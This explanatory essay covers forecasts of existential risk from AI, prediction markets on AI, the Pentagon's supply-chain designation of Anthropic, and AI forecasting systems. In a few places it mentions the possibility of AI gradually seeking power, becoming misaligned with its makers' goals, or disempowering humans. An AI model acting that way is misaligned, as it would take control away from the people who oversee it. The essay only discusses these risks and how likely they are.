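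### Eighty hours of argument

The Institute then ran a follow-up to see whether deeper study would change the skeptics' minds. Alexander described it in Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 3/11/24* (2024). Eleven skeptics, mainly superforecasters, initially estimated the risk at 0.1% on average, and eleven worried experts estimated it at 25%. The skeptics spent an average of 80 hours reading, questioning experts and arguing, and their average estimate rose to 0.12%. The worried group's fell to 20%, though several members attributed this to policy successes during the project. Each side could summarize the other's case well.

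Unfamiliarity with the arguments therefore can't explain much of these skeptics' doubt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) surveyed AI experts and found that those who knew least about AI safety were also the least concerned. Learning the arguments may make people worry, or people who are already worried may be more likely to learn them. The follow-up supports the second explanation, but it included few skeptics, and the Institute had chosen them for their doubt.

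Participants also looked for "cruxes", which the Forecasting Research Institute defined as questions resolving by 2030 whose answers would change their beliefs the most. But the two groups expected similar things over the next decade and disagreed about how fast AI would develop after that. The worried group predicted that AIs would collectively become more powerful than humans in 2045, while the skeptics predicted 2450. The skeptics thought that smart AI might still be bad at handling the physical world, and that people might choose not to deploy it. If AIs remain weaker than people until 2450, the risk by 2100 should be tiny, so the skeptics' low estimate is little evidence of whether they think powerful AI would be safe.

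Alexander found the date 2450 hard to take seriously. If people were still more powerful than AI by then, he would assume that a world war had left the survivors in caves. He put the risk of catastrophe at 20% rather than higher mainly because AIs might start to seek power only gradually, giving people several chances to fix the problem.

Alexander declined to adopt the superforecasters' figure. He had already lowered his own estimate after the original tournament and did not want to lower it again with every new study. He also knew at least ten superforecasters who were very worried, including members of the forecasting group Samotsvety, though he wondered whether he was cherry-picking. If superforecasters do split into two camps on this question, he wanted to know how often taking the median works in such cases. He also asked whether their skill might be limited to "near-term geopolitical"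 events.

### Who has been right about AI so far

By July 2026 Alexander was making a stronger claim on Astral Codex Ten, that "AI experts", including many rationalists and safety advocates, had outperformed superforecasters at predicting the course of AI. The tournament offers a way to check this. In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reported on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had resolved. Four of them concerned AI test results, and the Institute compared each group's probabilities with the outcomes.

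| AI result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH (competition problems) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad in 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts clearly did better on these questions, giving each result two to four times as much probability as the other group did. Both groups expected slower progress than occurred. All four results depended on the same rapid improvement in language models, so they provide much weaker evidence than four independent tests would.

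Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Experts did worse than superforecasters on climate technology. They expected machines to remove 0.60 million tons of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and the true figure was 0.01 million. Perhaps experts tend to expect a lot of progress in their own field, and in AI this turned out to be right. Individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple rule that extended current trends.

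In other contests, AI experts underestimated progress even more than professional forecasters did, according to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025). The machine learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt had forecasters predict scores on MATH and MMLU in 2021, and their guesses were much too low, both then and in his next contest. Alexander's claim is right about the tournament's AI questions, but it isn't a general rule. It also depends on who counts as an expert, because a machine learning researcher and a safety advocate may have very different expectations.

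For the risk of extinction, the Institute's more important result was that people's short-run forecasting accuracy had almost no correlation with their beliefs about any of the long-run risks. The results count against forecasters who expect slow progress, but they don't show whether 0.38% or 3% is closer to the truth. More questions resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have declared that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance, and experts gave it 9%.

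### Should governments use the numbers?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) that governments should not base decisions on any of these figures. They say a government must justify restricting people's freedom, and they think forecasters can't supply that justification. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but no past event resembles extinction by AI. Astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids, which nobody has observed hitting Earth, because they have a physical model and thousands of small impacts to extrapolate from. No such model exists for AI. Forecasters have only their own judgment, and Narayanan and Kapoor found that tournament participants' reasons were the same speculation anyone might offer.

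A good track record could make up for this if skill at forecasting ordinary events carried over to extinction. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it does. They also argue that a track record can't show whether someone exaggerates tiny risks. They imagine one forecaster who always knows the true probability, and another who also knows it but never forecasts below 1%. If the two answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, the first would need about a trillion questions to be 95% sure of a better Brier score.

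That figure is so large because each forecaster's score depends mostly on luck in which events happen. If both answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out, and the number of questions needed falls to about 80,000. Only about 800 of those concern events with a true probability below 1%. A forecasting site could collect 800 unlikely events, but it couldn't collect 800 that resemble extinction by AI, so their argument rests on the lack of comparable events.

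They also suspect that the published risks are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to take up AI safety or forecasting, and logarithmic scoring carries an infinite penalty for giving 0% to something that happens, which discourages very low forecasts. But after extinction, nobody would be left to apply that penalty. Their advice to trust forecasting experts over AI experts, if anyone, looks weaker now that the Institute has scored its AI questions.

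Molly Hickman (2024), who had worked for the Institute and then for Metaculus, replied in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* that everyone in the debate is already forecasting. For example, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, and Hickman asked by how much. She argued that numbers show how views change with the evidence, as when Metaculus' forecast of a Russian invasion of Ukraine rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 70% on February 11, two weeks before the invasion. That question had a deadline about a year away and a steady supply of relevant news, so the example supports forecasting wars more than it supports forecasting extinction.

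Another of her examples makes a better case for numbers, though by accident. She imagines a skeptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the skeptic's stated figure. Nobody could have caught the mistake if the skeptic had just called the risk "negligible".

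Narayanan and Kapoor's readers raised two further objections. One wrote that if the risk can't be estimated, nobody can be confident that restricting AI would increase it. Another pointed out that a forecast of catastrophe already takes into account whatever people will do to prevent it. If astronomers found an asteroid heading for Earth and everyone expected a mission to deflect it, the forecast risk would be low. That would be no reason to cancel the mission. The worried experts whose estimates fell after policy successes were giving this kind of probability. A government deciding whether to act needs to know the risk both with and without the action.

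Michael Dickens, who writes about how to prioritize charitable causes, usually believes Metaculus forecasts, but he came to distrust the aggregates after looking for a reliable figure for existential risk and not finding one. Metaculus users gave a 0.3% chance of human extinction before 2100, but their answers to a linked set of questions implied a 12% chance that more than 95% of people would die. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a higher probability to human extinction or disempowerment from losing control of AI than to the same outcome from any AI-related cause. Dickens decided to trust his own estimates, including a 50% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2100, though he called them poorly thought out.

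One reply to Dickens pointed him to Samotsvety's forecasts of AI risk, and another warned of self-selection among forecasters. Ezra Karger, the Institute's research director, accepts that experts and superforecasters may both be wrong, but thinks publishing their aggregate forecasts gives people a common starting point for explaining why they disagree.

The linked Metaculus questions give a wide range for that starting point. In early 2025, the median forecasts were a 33% chance of a catastrophe killing at least a tenth of humanity this century, a 40% chance that AI would be the cause if one happened, and a 50% chance that an AI catastrophe would kill at least 95% of people. Multiplying them gives about a 7% chance of an AI catastrophe that severe this century. The same calculation gives 0.3% with the lower-quartile forecasts and 34% with the upper-quartile forecasts.

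## Have real-money markets and AI forecasters given better answers about AI?

In January 2026, Alexander wrote on Astral Codex Ten that the big, legal prediction markets he had dreamed of in 2021 now existed. He had claimed that they would revolutionize society, but he did not feel that they had. Sports made up 81% of monthly trading on Kalshi and 37% on Polymarket, where people had also bet $686,000 on how often Elon Musk would tweet that week. Alexander regretted that his advocacy might have contributed to this.

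Alexander had no complaint about the markets' accuracy. Traders had put $6 million into a question on whether Iran's supreme leader would lose power by the end of the month, and he thought their estimate of 20% was probably the best anyone could make. He offered several explanations for why such forecasts had had so little effect. News organizations rarely quoted them, and officials might not act very differently on a 20% chance than on a 40% chance. Or perhaps people had started to argue a little more sensibly and nobody had noticed.

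His last explanation, that the sites may not have the right questions, matters most for AI. His list of questions that important disagreements depend on began with whether the AI bubble will pop, whether "scaling" (training larger models with more computing power) will lead to AGI, and whether AI will be misaligned, meaning that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. He also wanted to know whether selling American chips to China would help it win the AI race. Some questions of this kind take many years to settle, some depend on a policy that may never be adopted, and some are hard to write rules for. A site that earns its money from short-term sports bets has little reason to solve those problems.

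### What traders bet on

Dan Schwarz reached a similar conclusion in Asterisk (2026). He built Google's current internal prediction market and was later chief technology officer of Metaculus. He now runs FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, so he has a commercial interest in what replaces the markets. He found that 6,797 of about 194,000 markets on Kalshi and Polymarket might be useful to somebody. Only a few dozen tracked AI, and he thought they were too poor to help anyone choose a model, a supplier or a regulation.

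Schwarz also tested Alexander's old hope that more money would bring more accuracy. Heavily traded markets were more accurate among those that lasted at least 90 days, but he found no significant relationship among shorter ones. Trading on useful subjects has not grown since late 2024, and accuracy has not improved since early 2025. The result for longer markets is encouraging for AI questions, which tend to take a long time to resolve, but popular subjects may be easier to forecast, which could also explain the result.

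Larger sums also give people more reason to cheat. Just before US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, someone bet $32,000 that it would happen. Alexander argues that insider trading hurts other traders but makes prices more accurate. A reader of Astral Codex Ten, who put the winnings at over $400,000, worried that officials could profit most by betting on their own most surprising decisions. Someone replied that traders would allow for this, but the reader answered that doing so would make prices less accurate and still leave some temptation. The same problem could affect AI contracts, since employees of AI companies know release dates and announcements in advance. OpenAI fired an employee in 2026 for trading on prediction markets.

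The best-known AI contracts are bets on which company has the best model. Polymarket settles its monthly version using a leaderboard run by Arena, a site where users vote for whichever of two models' answers they prefer. According to DeFi Rate's *Google leads the race for November's best AI model* (2026), Anthropic won every month from February to September 2026 and Google won in October. People traded $36 million on the December 2025 contest alone, so Schwarz's total of $25 million for AI markets must leave out a lot of this betting. Kalshi's contracts are bets on particular models. In October a model that Kalshi had not listed came first, so every contract settled No.

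On November 24, Polymarket traders gave Google a 97% chance of winning November. With a week to go, a price like that mostly reflects the current leaderboard. It also doesn't measure how capable the models are, because some company would win every month even if none of the models improved. The lead can be small too. Google's top two models were 11 points apart, which on Arena's scale means that users prefer the higher one about 52% of the time. The contracts also use the ranking without "style control", an adjustment for things like length and formatting, so a model can rank higher by presenting its answers attractively.

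Alexander thought the leaderboard usually matched common-sense opinion. He found these markets more interesting the further off their end dates were, but in January Polymarket had none that ran past the middle of the year. A few contracts are closer to his questions. In late 2025, The Information reported that Kalshi and Polymarket traders gave OpenAI an 11% to 15% chance of announcing AGI in 2026. But OpenAI could announce AGI early for publicity, or build it and avoid the word.

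### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In his March 2026 column on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander used markets to judge an event whose outcome is now much clearer. The Pentagon had just declared Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a "supply-chain risk". Anthropic had asked for assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, and negotiations had failed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth tweeted that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Taken literally, this would have cut Anthropic off from data centers it needs to train and run its models.

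Traders gave only a 28% chance that the designation would stick. A contract that tracks Anthropic's value fell from about $550 billion to $475 billion, then recovered fully within a day or two. On Polymarket, the chance that the company would be valued at $500 billion or more in 2026 fell from 90% to 76%, then rose to 83%.

Alexander gave two main reasons for the calm. He thought Anthropic would probably win in court, because the Pentagon planned to keep using Claude for six months and had signed a similar contract with OpenAI. Lawyers also thought the law covered only work done on Pentagon contracts, so losing would put about 10% of Anthropic's business at risk. The publicity had also moved Claude from 120th place in the App Store to first. Alexander was impressed that the markets had led him to a view he wouldn't otherwise have considered.

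The forecast about the courts now looks poor. The Pentagon had used two separate laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk. In August a federal judge in San Francisco found one designation unlawful, but on September 25 an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one (Press Rundown, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse argues that the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). FutureSearch's AI system gives only an 11% chance that Anthropic will be rid of both designations by May 21, 2027, mainly because a rehearing would take so long.

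If "stick" means a designation was still in force in November, the 28% forecast has a Brier score of 0.52, about twice as bad as a 50% forecast. But this is only one forecast, and events with a 28% chance happen more than a quarter of the time.

The wording of related markets mattered a lot. In late March, traders in Manifold's *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* gave an 85% chance that a court would grant an injunction against the designation. A San Francisco judge soon granted one, and Manifold resolved that option Yes. But a Metaculus question on whether Anthropic would be a designated supply-chain risk on May 1 also resolved Yes, because the injunction did not remove the second designation. Someone who had seen only the Manifold figure could easily have expected the Metaculus question to resolve No.

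Traders also expected the courts to move faster than they did. In May, when only nine people had traded, Manifold's *Will the DC Circuit rule for Anthropic on the merits* (2026) gave a 55% chance of a favorable ruling by the end of August. An automated trader bet against it, putting the chance at 10% to 15% because the court typically takes about five months to decide after hearing arguments. The deadline passed without a ruling.

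The markets were more convincing on the damage to Anthropic. The September ruling upheld restrictions on the military's use of Claude and on contractors' use of it for Pentagon work, the narrow reading Alexander had expected to prevail. FutureSearch, citing Anthropic's securities filing, puts government contracts at less than 2% of the company's revenue. The traders could therefore be right that the designation would do little harm even if Anthropic lost in court.

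### Conditional markets and hedging

Alexander considers conditional markets the strongest case for prediction markets changing how people make decisions. In one market, traders bet on what will happen if a government adopts a policy, and in another, on what will happen if it doesn't. But the gap between the two prices may not be the policy's effect. Suppose there is a 25% chance of a frightening AI accident before a vote on a safety law. After an accident, the law has a 90% chance of passing, and the risk of a later disaster is 20% with the law and 22% without it. If there is no accident, the law has a 10% chance of passing, and the risk is 4% with it and 6% without it. The law cuts the risk by two points either way. But because it passes mostly after an accident, traders should put the risk at 16% if it passes and about 6.6% if it fails, which makes the law appear to make a disaster much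 more likely.

Alexander, who used the example of an oil discovery before an election, proposed adding a second pair of markets to forecast the first pair's prices on the day before the vote. By then everyone will know whether there has been an accident, so the prices with and without the law will be either 20% and 22% or 4% and 6%. Today's forecasts average 8% and 10%, which gives the correct gap of two points. Alexander accepted that this method can fail if something traders don't know about affects both the decision and the outcome. In AI policy, that could be confidential test results that a company has shown to legislators.

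The March column also described MNX, a cryptocurrency exchange announced by Stephen Grugett and Ian Philips of Manifold for trading AI-related contracts. One contract, ECI26, lets people bet on the highest score any AI will reach by the end of the year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one scale. Its price measures expected progress better than a bet on who leads Arena, because it should rise if people expect AI in general to improve faster.

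Grugett wants people to use MNX for hedging, or reducing risks they already face. Vitalik Buterin, who created the cryptocurrency Ethereum, had recently argued that informed traders need someone willing to lose money to them, and that today's sites depend on people with bad opinions to fill that role. People who hedge will accept a small average loss in return for less risk. In Buterin's example, a biotech share will be worth $80 to $120 if one party wins an election and $60 to $100 if the other does. An owner who bets $10 on the second party ends up with $70 to $110 whichever party wins.

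A company that would lose customers if AI improved quickly could use ECI26 in the same way. But if many companies did this, they could push the price above the score traders expect, just as insurance costs more than the average claim.

### AI superforecasters

In January, Alexander suggested that the markets' real purpose might be to train and test AI superforecasters. In July he wrote on Astral Codex Ten that these had arrived. They are usually leading models, such as ChatGPT or Claude, with added software that guides them through a long research process. He asked FutureSearch's system how likely the rate of colds was to halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8, cited 212 sources and gave 7%. A rival system from Preseen gave 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5% to 10%, depending on how she read the question. The agreement is reassuring, but the forecasts can't be checked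 until 2040.

The developers reported more striking results from trading. Preseen's founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and FutureSearch reported beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believed them but said the stock market result could be luck. He also noted that an AI can bet on hundreds of markets a week, including many where the possible profit is too small to justify hours of a person's research. An AI could therefore make a lot of money without having better judgment than the best human forecasters. Preseen's founder did not expect to repeat his success, because his AI had already taken the easy money. Developers whose systems lost money are also less likely to report their results.

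Metaculus provides a fairer comparison because people and AI systems forecast the same questions there. Alexander extended its trends to estimate that the best AIs would score about 31 in July, compared with 36 for the site's Pro Forecasters, whom Metaculus picks for their track records. At the recent rate of improvement, AIs would catch up in about six months.

He also looked at the Metaculus Cup, a seasonal contest of about fifty questions. People took the top two places in the spring, and Preseen's AI came third. Partway through the summer contest, only two of the people from the spring's top ten were still in it, along with two AIs, and one of Preseen's systems had dropped to 40th. Results that change this much depend heavily on luck. Alexander concluded that the best people and the best AIs were too close to tell apart, with AIs perhaps slightly ahead in finance and people slightly ahead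 elsewhere.

Metaculus (2026) had been more skeptical in a review of the evidence through May. Its Pros had beaten the AIs in every comparison by then. Most published claims that AIs had caught up relied on backtesting, which tests a system on events that have already happened. The system may have learned the answer in training or found it in a search result. One system, the AIA Forecaster, had a Brier score of 0.108 on past questions, compared with 0.111 for superforecasters. Its test on future events covered only 64 markets and did not include a panel of superforecasters.

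In September, Metaculus published a result more favorable to the AIs. Ten Pros and the ten best AI systems had forecast the same 99 questions between January and April, and Metaculus combined each group's forecasts. The score for each question was 100 times the logarithm of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome divided by the Pros' probability. The AI team's average score was −1.25. On a yes-or-no question, that is like giving the correct answer 49.4% when the Pros give it 50%. A tie is well within the margin of error. In the second quarter of 2025, the AI team had scored −20, which is like giving 41% to the Pros' 50%.

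Nine of the ten Pros still beat every individual AI. But the Pros had three days for each question and could read each other's forecasts and comments, while the AIs had an hour and a half and could not see the Pros' forecasts. Many of the best systems also used models from OpenAI's GPT-5 series, which newer models have since overtaken, so AI forecasters have probably improved. The results support Alexander's view that the Pros and the AIs are close.

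Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, especially when the humans work in teams with simple software. They think much of what happens is random, and that skilled people are already close to the limit of what anyone can predict. Alexander could not find a decisive refutation. He treats the prediction as a test of whether AI will far surpass people at other complicated skills too, and expects a clear answer within two years. The near-tie in the spring doesn't help settle the dispute, since both sides would expect AIs to reach the level of top forecasters.

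A reader of Astral Codex Ten argued that there is a limit on forecasting because the distant future of chaotic systems depends on details too small to measure. Alexander replied that nobody can forecast the weather six months ahead, but six-day forecasts have improved greatly since 1990, so a limit exists but people may be far below it. Another reader thought that trusted AI forecasts could change the events they describe. For example, if an AI predicts that colds will become rare, fewer people may pay for the air filters that would make them rare.

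Nearly all of these tests involve events a few months away. Alexander also asked the two systems about a treaty between the United States and China to slow down AI, enforced by cryptographic checks on what data centers are doing. FutureSearch gave it a 1% chance and Preseen gave it 2.2%. The AI safety movement, to which he belongs, had recently put much of its money and energy into achieving one. Alexander decided that the question was too unlike those on which AI superforecasters had proved themselves, and recalled that AI experts had beaten human superforecasters on AI before. He did not argue that even a 1% chance could justify great effort if the treaty would prevent a catastrophe. He admitted that rejecting AI superforecasters "the first time they really challenge my worldview" was "a bad look", since he had just predicted that other people would be too stubborn to trust them.
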